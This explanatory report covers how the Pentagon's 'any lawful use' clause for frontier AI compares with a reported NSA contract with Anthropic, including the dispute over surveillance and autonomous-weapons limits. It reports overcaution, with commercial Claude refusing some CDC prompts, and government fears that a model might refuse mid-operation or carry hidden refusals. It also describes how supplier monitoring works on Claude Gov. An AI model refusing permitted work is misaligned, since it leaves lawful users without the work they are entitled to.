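# How US Intelligence Agencies and the Pentagon Differ on Limits for Frontier AI

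## Who buys frontier AI for national security, and what limits its use

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War) insists that companies selling it frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, let it use them for anything the law allows. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the Pentagon that intercepts and analyses foreign communications. In May 2026, however, US officials said the NSA was close to a contract with the AI company Anthropic that left out this "any lawful use" clause and kept the model away from Americans' data, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

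Anthropic was also an odd choice of supplier because the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a company from contracts on security grounds. Axios had reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, despite the designation.

### The buyers

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis for the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

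A contract with the Pentagon does not necessarily cover the intelligence agencies inside it. When OpenAI agreed to terms for classified work in early 2026, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). A company can therefore have one agreement with the department and a different one, or none, with the NSA.

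The intelligence community consists of 18 organisations with no single commander. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts nine of them in the Pentagon: the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which builds and runs spy satellites) and the intelligence arms of five armed services. Seven more are offices within civilian departments and the Coast Guard. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are independent.

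The Director of National Intelligence is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. The director coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, sets priorities and shapes the national intelligence budget, but does not directly command the agencies. The nine inside the Pentagon are under the command of the Secretary of Defense.

The NSA answers to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence for different purposes. Its governing directive, the Department of Defense's *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)* (2010), gives the Secretary "authority, direction, and control" over the agency. An under secretary for intelligence exercises that control day to day, an arrangement the Congressional Research Service's primer on the post also describes. When the NSA supports military operations, the Secretary assigns the tasks and decides how urgent they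 are. The Director of National Intelligence assigns the agency's national intelligence work, determines the national part of its budget, and has some authority over its purchasing and information technology. The under secretary also reports to the Director of National Intelligence, in a second role as Director of Defense Intelligence, while reporting to the Secretary as under secretary.

The divide between the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon is partly a divide within the Defense Department. The CIA could set its own policy on AI contracts because the Secretary of Defense does not run it, but the NSA is part of his department. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the "any lawful use" clause be added to any department contract for AI services, and the order as written also covered the NSA. The permission to keep using Anthropic's model came from above him, from the White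 House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

### How a model reaches a classified network

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, on computers that the supplier or its cloud partner controls. US intelligence agencies keep their classified networks off the public internet, so they need a copy of the model installed inside those networks. The agencies run their classified models mainly on a cloud that Amazon Web Services operates for them, in data centres physically separate from its commercial ones.

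The government gets much of its frontier AI through contractors. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with national security contractors that build its model, Claude, into systems they supply to the government, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the supply-chain risk designation. One of these contractors is the software company Palantir. The government may therefore deal directly with a contractor or a cloud company rather than with the firm that trained the model.

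Hardware narrows the choice further. In May 2026, the newest versions of ChatGPT needed an Nvidia chip that was in short supply in the classified data centres, which kept the CIA and the NSA from testing or using them. Anthropic's Mythos could also run on the previous generation of chips. A shortage like this leaves an agency with fewer competing suppliers when it negotiates.

A central issue in Anthropic's lawsuit was what the supplier can see after delivery. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before a new Claude model is used, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its behaviour, giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. Once deployed, the model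 does not change, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and have the customer replace the old one.

Much of this account comes from Anthropic's own witnesses, but the government did not contradict it, though it had good reason to. A Pentagon memorandum of March 2026 had warned that Anthropic might disable its model during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that the company had the access to do so. Lin held that the designation was unlawful, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting in September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

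A supplier can monitor how its model is used more closely if it runs the service itself. OpenAI says that its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only, that it operates and updates the safety filters, and that security-cleared OpenAI staff are involved. It argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Because the system is classified, outsiders can do little to check these claims.

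### Four layers of guardrail

A guardrail, in the broad sense, is any limit on what a model may be used for. Guardrails come in four layers: law, agency policy, contract terms (including the supplier's usage policy), and technical safeguards in and around the model. For example, an NSA analyst might ask a model to summarize several hundred intercepted messages. The target is a foreign official, but one of his correspondents is American. When an agency picks up an American's communications while lawfully targeting a foreigner, lawyers call it incidental collection.

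The law first determines whether the NSA may have the messages at all. Congress writes the surveillance statutes, within the Constitution, and only Congress can amend them. Presidents have added executive orders, which a later president can change alone. In *Executive Order 12333 and National Security Council Intelligence Directive 6*, the NSA cites one such order as its authority to collect signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted communications and other signals. The order allows collection for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. If the analyst's messages were collected lawfully and for such a purpose, the request meets this legal requirement, and it makes little legal difference whether a person or a machine writes the summary.

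Explaining Anthropic's objection, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". People with security clearances can uncover a breach of the law. They include the NSA's lawyers and inspector general, Congress's intelligence committees and, for some kinds of surveillance, a special court, but not normally a supplier.

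**Agency policy.** Once the agency has the American's messages, the Pentagon's own rules determine what an analyst may do with them. The department writes these rules, and the Attorney General has to approve them. One manual governs all of the Pentagon's intelligence organisations, and an annex to it covers signals intelligence that affects the privacy of US persons (broadly, citizens, permanent residents and certain US organisations). *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* (Kris, 2021) analyses the redacted version of the annex that the NSA released in January 2021.

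The president can have agency policy rewritten quickly, as he did with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. He gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and officials the same time to produce a policy on AI in national security systems. Every agency with a national security role then had to revise its own rules to match and review them each year. Some of the new guidance would go in a classified annex. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance, so the people best placed to notice a breach either work for the agency that commits it or hold a clearance to inspect it.

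**Contract and usage policy.** At this layer, an AI company can limit use through its usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models. A government contract can adopt those rules, soften them or set them aside. Anthropic's ordinary policy would bar the analyst's request to summarize one foreign official's correspondence, but a government addendum allows analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which would cover the request. By January 2026, the version for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

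Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier's rules don't apply, so the analyst is bound only by law and agency policy. A term that excludes Americans' data is harder to apply when the material being analyzed includes an American's messages. The analyst may have to remove those messages before using the model, or the exclusion may cover only searches aimed at Americans, depending on the wording of a classified contract.

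Neither party can rewrite a signed contract alone, although a large buyer can press for new terms or take its business elsewhere. Lin found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically or monitor directly, so it would have to learn of a violation from the government, a contractor or the press. Anthropic might then end the contract, the remedy OpenAI names for a breach of its own agreement.

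**Technical safeguards.** The last layer is in the software. A supplier trains its model to refuse certain requests and may add filters that monitor traffic and sometimes intervene. Commercial Claude has both. These safeguards can also affect customers with no bad intent. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, refuses less. Its only monitor gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. Our analyst would probably get the summary, and only the government would see any warning in the score.

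The supplier builds this layer, but the buyer can negotiate over it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a Pentagon contract document contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew that confirmation hours later. Whether or not the phrase was in the signed contract, someone at the Pentagon considered refusal rates important enough to put in writing.

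NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can block or degrade a system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A model that Anthropic hands over and can no longer access easily meets this requirement. Filters that a supplier runs and updates itself are harder to reconcile with it, unless the government approves the changes or does not consider them material.

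### Two senses of "looser"

"Looser" can mean two things when comparing the Pentagon's rules for AI with those of the intelligence agencies. It can mean that an organisation accepts fewer supplier limits, which the AI company sets through its usage policy, the contract or technical safeguards. It can also mean that the whole set of guardrails leaves the organisation a wider range of permitted uses.

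The Pentagon wants to be bound only by law and its own policy, not by limits the supplier adds, while the NSA was reportedly ready to accept an added restriction. In that sense, the Pentagon's position is looser.

An "any lawful use" clause does not show whether the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies may do more with a model, because the clause is only as wide as the legal powers of the office that holds it. It would not let a military payroll office do more than payroll, and the NSA does not need it to read foreign governments' communications. A supplier's limit may also make little difference to an agency if it forbids something the agency's own legal rules already forbid or tightly restrict. Officials gave roughly that reason for the spy agencies' willingness to accept limits on surveillance of Americans.

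Ranking the two by permitted uses would require comparing everything each may do under all four layers, but the NSA's contract and parts of the policy that governs it are classified.

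## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon asked for "any lawful use" before it had a written policy requiring it. In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the August 2026 ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

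On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth turned this bargaining position into a rule for every supplier. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), went to the Pentagon's senior leaders, its combatant commanders and the directors of its defense agencies. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

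The reason he gave for the clause was concern about limits on military applications, but the clause he ordered covers any lawful use, military or not. In the same paragraph he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of truthful answers. He seems to have seen a model's political slant and a supplier's rules of use as much the same problem: a private company's values built into a government tool.

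Most of the memorandum is about speed, which helps explain the Pentagon's impatience with suppliers' rules. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which would be hard if the department had to negotiate a list of permitted uses each time. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons largely because of that kind of unreliability, so the two sides disagreed about the risk itself as well as the contract wording.

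### What the clause changes

Under the "any lawful use" clause, the department can use the model in any way that the law and department policy allow, without also needing the supplier's permission.

Suppose an intelligence office in the Pentagon has lawfully bought records on several million Americans from a data broker, showing where their phones have been, which websites they visited and whom they know. The office wants a model to combine the records into a profile of each person and flag the unusual ones. The terms Anthropic was offering would forbid this as mass surveillance of Americans even if the office's lawyers approved it, while an "any lawful use" clause would require only the lawyers' approval.

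Amodei had this kind of case in mind when he argued, in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported, that powerful AI can combine individually innocuous records into a comprehensive portrait of any citizen's life, at scale. Before such models existed, an agency with the same records would have needed an impractical number of analysts to do this, so the law had little reason to forbid it.

The second case is a drone that picks its own targets and fires without a person confirming the choice. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that it can comply with the law of war, and it passes the reviews that the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires. Anthropic's terms would still bar the department from using Claude to run it. They would allow much of the surrounding work, such as sorting through hours of surveillance footage and suggesting targets, as long as a person decided whether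 to fire. With the "any lawful use" clause in the contract, the department could let Claude make that decision too, if its own lawyers and policy allowed it.

The clause makes the Pentagon's position looser only in that the department accepts fewer limits from suppliers. A supplier can no longer object to a use that the government considers lawful, and the people who first judge whether a use is lawful work for the department that wants to use the model. They also apply the department's own policy. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute. Michael was also negotiating with Anthropic.

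### From the July 2025 contract to the February deadline

Anthropic's restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon signed its two-year contract with the company in July 2025, and nobody at the department seems to have considered them dangerous. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions applied, after 18 months of vetting. The company's government customers praised the model.

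GenAI.mil was a much larger project. Hegseth wanted it to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every level of classification. In the talks over the platform, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic defended its two exceptions differently. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. This suggests that the weapons exception could lapse as the technology improves.

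Anthropic also had a reliability argument about surveillance, which Judge Lin summarized in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argued that Claude might retrieve far more information than the user intended and so break privacy laws by accident. But Amodei's other point, that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, would get stronger as models improved.

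In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the discussion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

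Michael later described what is probably the same conversation in a court declaration. He stated that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operational decisions. Both descriptions fit the same words, because an offer to make exceptions in an emergency can sound like a demand for approval to someone who would have to call during a missile attack.

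Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from that day until 4 March. The emails became public in the summer through one of Anthropic's lawsuits, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was hoping to hear Anthropic's "revised POV". Amodei repeated the two limits. On 15 January he sent a detailed explanation of the proposed guardrails. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

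Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected treating defensive weapons separately: "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." In another email, he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

In the emails, Amodei wrote mostly about what the model could safely do and what the law left open, while Michael wrote mostly about who should decide. More detail about Claude's failure modes was therefore unlikely to persuade Michael, and an assurance that the Pentagon obeys the law did not address Amodei's concern that the law was out of date. The tone stayed civil, and Lin called the private negotiations "staid and respectful", in contrast to what officials were soon posting in public.

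Michael's position has also drawn criticism. His financial disclosures showed that he had held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. That is a reason to be cautious about his motives, but it doesn't show whether his argument was right.

By February, both sides were also making their case in public. Amodei had published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Michael complained to reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". On 15 February, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of that message.

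Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold "veto power" over it. He gave the company until the evening of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply its model without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

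On the night of 25–26 February, Anthropic received new contract language from the Pentagon, which defense officials had called their final offer. Anthropic replied that the language made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026). The company said that the Pentagon had framed the text as a compromise but added "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", as quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

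If the Pentagon promises to keep a person in control of a weapon "as appropriate", it also decides when human control is appropriate, and the supplier has no test for whether a decision breaches the promise. The Pentagon could reply that contracts and regulations routinely use such phrases because nobody can list every situation in advance, but the phrase matters more when the dispute is about who has the final say. Amodei told Michael that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

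On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave the department's assurances publicly in a post that Finviz reproduced. He wrote that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He also repeated the demand for "all lawful purposes". The post describes what the department wanted at the time, but because it isn't a contract term, the next secretary could reverse it without breaking any agreement.

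Amodei answered that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. Michael then called him a liar with "a God-complex". Some members of Congress were unhappy with the public dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, said the Pentagon should have listened to a company willing to give up business and then privately worked out "what they're really trying to solve".

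**The bulk-data proposal.** According to Coinlive's summary of a memo Amodei wrote to his staff, the Pentagon also proposed, at the end, removing a clause about the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". This proposal is known mainly from Amodei's side. The clause would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude on purchased records like those in the example above. Without it, the Pentagon could have argued that a ban on "mass surveillance" didn't apply, because analysing data the government already owns isn't surveillance.

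Amodei wrote the memo as his rival OpenAI was announcing its own Pentagon deal, and he used it to accuse OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of systematic deception, The Decoder reported. The account is partisan and, as cited here, second-hand. If the account is accurate, the surveillance dispute had narrowed to one fairly specific use by the end.

The deadline passed on 27 February without an agreement, and President Trump and Hegseth announced that afternoon that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. But Michael kept negotiating, and on 4 March, after reviewing Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers, he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

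### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's argument starts from the premise that decisions about war and intelligence belong to people who answer to voters. Hegseth said that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic accepts that principle, and Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But in the company's view, declining to sell a product for a particular purpose isn't the same as making a military decision. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) to the federal appeals court in Washington acknowledges that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

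The reply is good when the buyer can go elsewhere. According to Anthropic's complaint, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time, so limits on Claude in practice limited what the military could do with frontier AI there. That helps the Pentagon's case. But Hegseth had told Amodei that there were plenty of other vendors, and a buyer with that many options is little affected by one vendor's terms. His threat to use the Defense Production Act also weakened the Pentagon's case, because if the government can compel a company to sell without conditions, the company was never free to decline.

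Democratic authority also includes Congress. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, took the dispute as evidence that Congress needed to pass binding rules for AI in national security. Where Congress hasn't legislated, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the choice of how to use AI to the executive branch, while a supplier's limit leaves part of that choice to an unelected company.

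The Pentagon's other, more practical concern is that a supplier could stop an operation. Michael said he had come to fear that a model might refuse in the middle of one, as Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In court, the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle said that the military was worried about "an operational veto" on lawful uses and about restrictions hidden in the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) for giving too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when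 a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic says it had no such power because it could not access the model once it was deployed. Its lawyer told the appeals court that it also did not want to second-guess operations. The court record doesn't show whether the worry behind the executive's question was about Claude's competence, the ethics of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

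A contractual ban differs from a veto over an operation because the parties agree on it in advance and everyone can plan around it. If commanders broke the ban in an emergency, the contract would not stop the model from working, though Anthropic could complain afterwards and perhaps end the relationship. Michael's objection has force against the offer of case-by-case exceptions, which would have had officers asking a company for permission during a crisis. Without the exceptions, officers would not have had to ask, but the department would have had a rigid rule and no lawful way around it in an unforeseen emergency.

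The "any lawful use" clause doesn't solve the separate problem of refusals built into the model. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgments into a future model whatever the contract said. Lin pointed out that, if so, accepting the clause would not have changed the risk. The department can test each model before using it, though no test covers every situation. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Better testing and a second supplier would help more against hidden refusals than a new clause.

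Third, the Pentagon argues that the law already forbids what Anthropic fears. Parnell made this claim about surveillance. Amodei replied to Michael that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law doesn't rule it out. They can both be right, because the two sides haven't agreed on what "mass surveillance" means. Parnell may have meant unlawful spying on citizens, whereas Amodei's example was analyzing records the government could obtain legally.

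The Pentagon's legal argument is weaker on autonomous weapons. In the post, Parnell said only that the department didn't want weapons operating without human involvement, and did not call them illegal. Protection against such weapons depends heavily on the department's own policy and intentions. Critics of Anthropic's position could fairly answer that a company's policy is no more permanent, since Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the same talks. But changing a signed contract would at least have required both parties' consent.

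### Why the Pentagon would not write the exclusions down

The Pentagon's refusal to rule out doing either thing made many people suspicious, because it would seem to give up nothing by agreeing if it had no intention of doing them. But the refusal can be explained without assuming bad faith.

Part of the disagreement is over who decides whether a given system is autonomous or a given search is mass surveillance. Missile defense is a hard case because there may be too little time for a person to approve each shot. Michael's refusal to distinguish defensive from offensive weapons makes sense here, because the same software might guide an interceptor or a strike, and a contract that permits one and forbids the other invites argument. Once a limit is in the contract, Anthropic has a say in what the limit means and can threaten to leave over a disagreement. Parnell objected to this, saying that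 no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

The department may also later need uses of AI that it does not intend now. If an enemy deployed autonomous weapons that a human-controlled force couldn't keep up with, the Pentagon might want to change its policy, and would not want to ask a supplier first. Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose makes the most sense as a way to keep such options open. And if Anthropic won two exceptions, other suppliers could ask for their own, leaving commanders with different rules for each model.

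These are serious reasons, but they are more convincing for weapons than for surveillance of Americans. It is hard to think of an emergency in which the military would have to profile millions of citizens within minutes, with no time to consult anyone. The claim that such surveillance is illegal also makes the refusal harder to explain, because a ban on something already illegal would barely restrict the department. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael objected that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He may have been thinking mainly of weapons, but if he also meant surveillance, he was conceding that some of what Anthropic wanted to prohibit was legal.

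The Pentagon might answer that a phrase as broad as "bulk acquisition and analysis of data" could prohibit innocent work, such as a search for foreign agents in a large commercial dataset that happens to include Americans. That worry is reasonable, but a narrower definition, or an exemption for searches aimed at foreigners, would address much of it while keeping the protection that deleting the phrase would have removed.

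The email of 4 March makes it harder to see the Pentagon's refusal as purely a matter of principle. Michael thought the two sides were nearly there after reading a draft from Anthropic, which was still insisting on two limits. That would be odd if the Pentagon could accept no supplier limit of any kind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that some people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed they had been "within inches" of a deal, but it gives Hegseth's bottom line as "all lawful uses". Perhaps Michael was more willing to compromise than Hegseth. Or perhaps the draft kept the exceptions in name but qualified them until they no longer limited anything, which is what Anthropic had accused the Pentagon of doing a week earlier.

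## The NSA contract that left the clause out

Less than three months after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, US officials described a new contract with the company. It contained one of the two limits the Pentagon had rejected. Nearly everything public about this contract comes from a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in May 2026. The unnamed officials described the missing clause and the exclusion for Americans' data. They also said that the contract was classified and that the White House wanted it to be a model for other companies.

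Nobody confirmed this on the record. Anthropic, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment. A White House spokesman, Steven Cheung, complained about "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny any specific one. The officials were describing an unfinished contract, so its terms may have changed afterwards.

The same officials said Susie Wiles let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model to get around a chip shortage. In mid-April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had described talks about using the model within the federal government. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then met Amodei, and sources told Axios that the next steps would probably involve departments other than the Pentagon. Wiles's authorisation went further, because it covered the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

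The contract's legal basis is not public, and neither is Hegseth's view of it. Michael showed no sign of softening in May, when he was asked whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favor. He answered "not at the Department of War", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

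### The terms side by side

The most useful Pentagon agreement for comparison is the one with OpenAI, because OpenAI published its main clauses in February and March 2026.

| | NSA contract with Anthropic, as reported | Pentagon agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Full list unknown; no "any lawful use" wording | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
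| Surveillance limit | No use on Americans' data; exact wording unknown | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially acquired data |
| Weapons limit | Unknown | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Who approved | Wiles authorised continued use; who approved the contract is unknown | Hegseth ordered the clause for all the department's AI contracts; who signed this one is unknown |
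| What is public | Unnamed officials' description of an unfinished contract | Excerpts that OpenAI released |

The Pentagon's terms are looser on supplier limits. They allow any lawful use, with some exceptions, most of which refer back to the law or to the department's own policy.

The two agreements may be more similar on surveillance than they look. OpenAI's agreement forbids using the technology to deliberately track or monitor Americans. The officials first described the NSA term as excluding a kind of data, regardless of how an analyst wants to use it. But the same newspaper article later describes limits meant to stop the technology from being used for surveillance of Americans, which would restrict its use, as OpenAI's agreement does. If the later description is accurate, the NSA was about to accept a term similar to the one the Pentagon had already given OpenAI.

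The narrower reading also fits better with how the NSA uses Mythos. The agency has used it to look for weaknesses in the US military's own networks, which are full of Americans' emails and personnel files. A tester who breaks in will reach some of them. A term that ruled out all contact with Americans' data would make this work very awkward, so the term probably either defines "data" more narrowly or covers only material gathered for intelligence. This is a guess that only the classified text could confirm.

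Leaving out the "any lawful use" clause affects more than surveillance, because the parties then have to either write down what the NSA may do or rely on Anthropic's usage policy with any exceptions they negotiate. There is no public account of which they chose.

They also don't mention weapons. An agency that intercepts communications has little reason to ask for a model that fires missiles, and the negotiators may have skipped the subject. But the NSA also supports military operations, and its intelligence can inform decisions about whom to strike.

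### Whether anyone signed it

No public source shows whether Anthropic and the government signed the contract. Evidence from the following months is hard to reconcile with the idea that they signed in May or June and the NSA then worked under the new terms.

In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version of the model, after the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. One person familiar with the matter said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions "under prior arrangements", according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Those arrangements could be the contract or something older and less formal.

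Defense One also relayed a US official's account, given to The Economist's defence editor, of how the NSA's red teams were authorised to use Mythos. These teams attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The official said their authority had come through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to the model. If so, at least those teams were not relying on the contract that officials had described a month earlier.

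By August, officials were telling the New York Times that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. That wording suggests the contract may not have been finished, but a contract can cover experiments too, and officials may have chosen the word because the Pentagon was insisting that its ban on Anthropic was absolute. The contract is classified, so the two sides could have signed it without announcing it. The terms reported in May are therefore best treated as what some officials then expected the government to agree to.

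### The chip shortage

The officials' practical explanation for Wiles's decision starts with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which combines a general-purpose processor with the chips that do most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The superchip needs a lot of electricity and specialised liquid cooling, so a cloud company cannot just install it in a building designed for older machines.

Classified work makes the upgrade slower still, because a company can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to meet the stricter security rules. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had also budgeted too little in earlier years. They could have moved some problems to unclassified networks, where newer chips were available, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

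The shortage held back the newest versions of ChatGPT but not Mythos, which ran more efficiently on Grace Blackwell chips but didn't require them. The officials gave no technical reason for the difference. A large model generally has to be split across the memory of many chips that constantly exchange results, and engineers write the software that runs it with particular chips in mind. Older chips can often run the model if engineers adapt that software and either accept slower answers or use more chips. OpenAI may therefore have required Grace Blackwell chips because of what it was prepared to support on classified networks, and with enough effort it could perhaps have supported older ones.

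OpenAI had other obstacles. In February, it was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*, though it had just announced a partnership with Amazon. Even with the right chips, the NSA would have needed its own contract with OpenAI.

Anthropic, by contrast, had been on classified networks longer than any other frontier company. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis among the work national security agencies were already doing with Claude.

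The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, partly to build facilities that could house Grace Blackwell. In May, Congress still had to approve the money. To get some computing capacity sooner, the administration was "reprogramming" $800 million meant for other purposes. Even if Congress had approved the $9 billion at once, the cloud companies would have needed considerable time to build the data centres. So while the NSA was negotiating with Anthropic, it could not expect to get the newest ChatGPT models soon.

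### What the NSA wanted from Mythos

The shortage of substitutes mattered because the NSA badly wanted Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and at first gave access to about 40 organisations. It publicly named only 12 of them, and one of Axios's sources said the NSA was among the rest.

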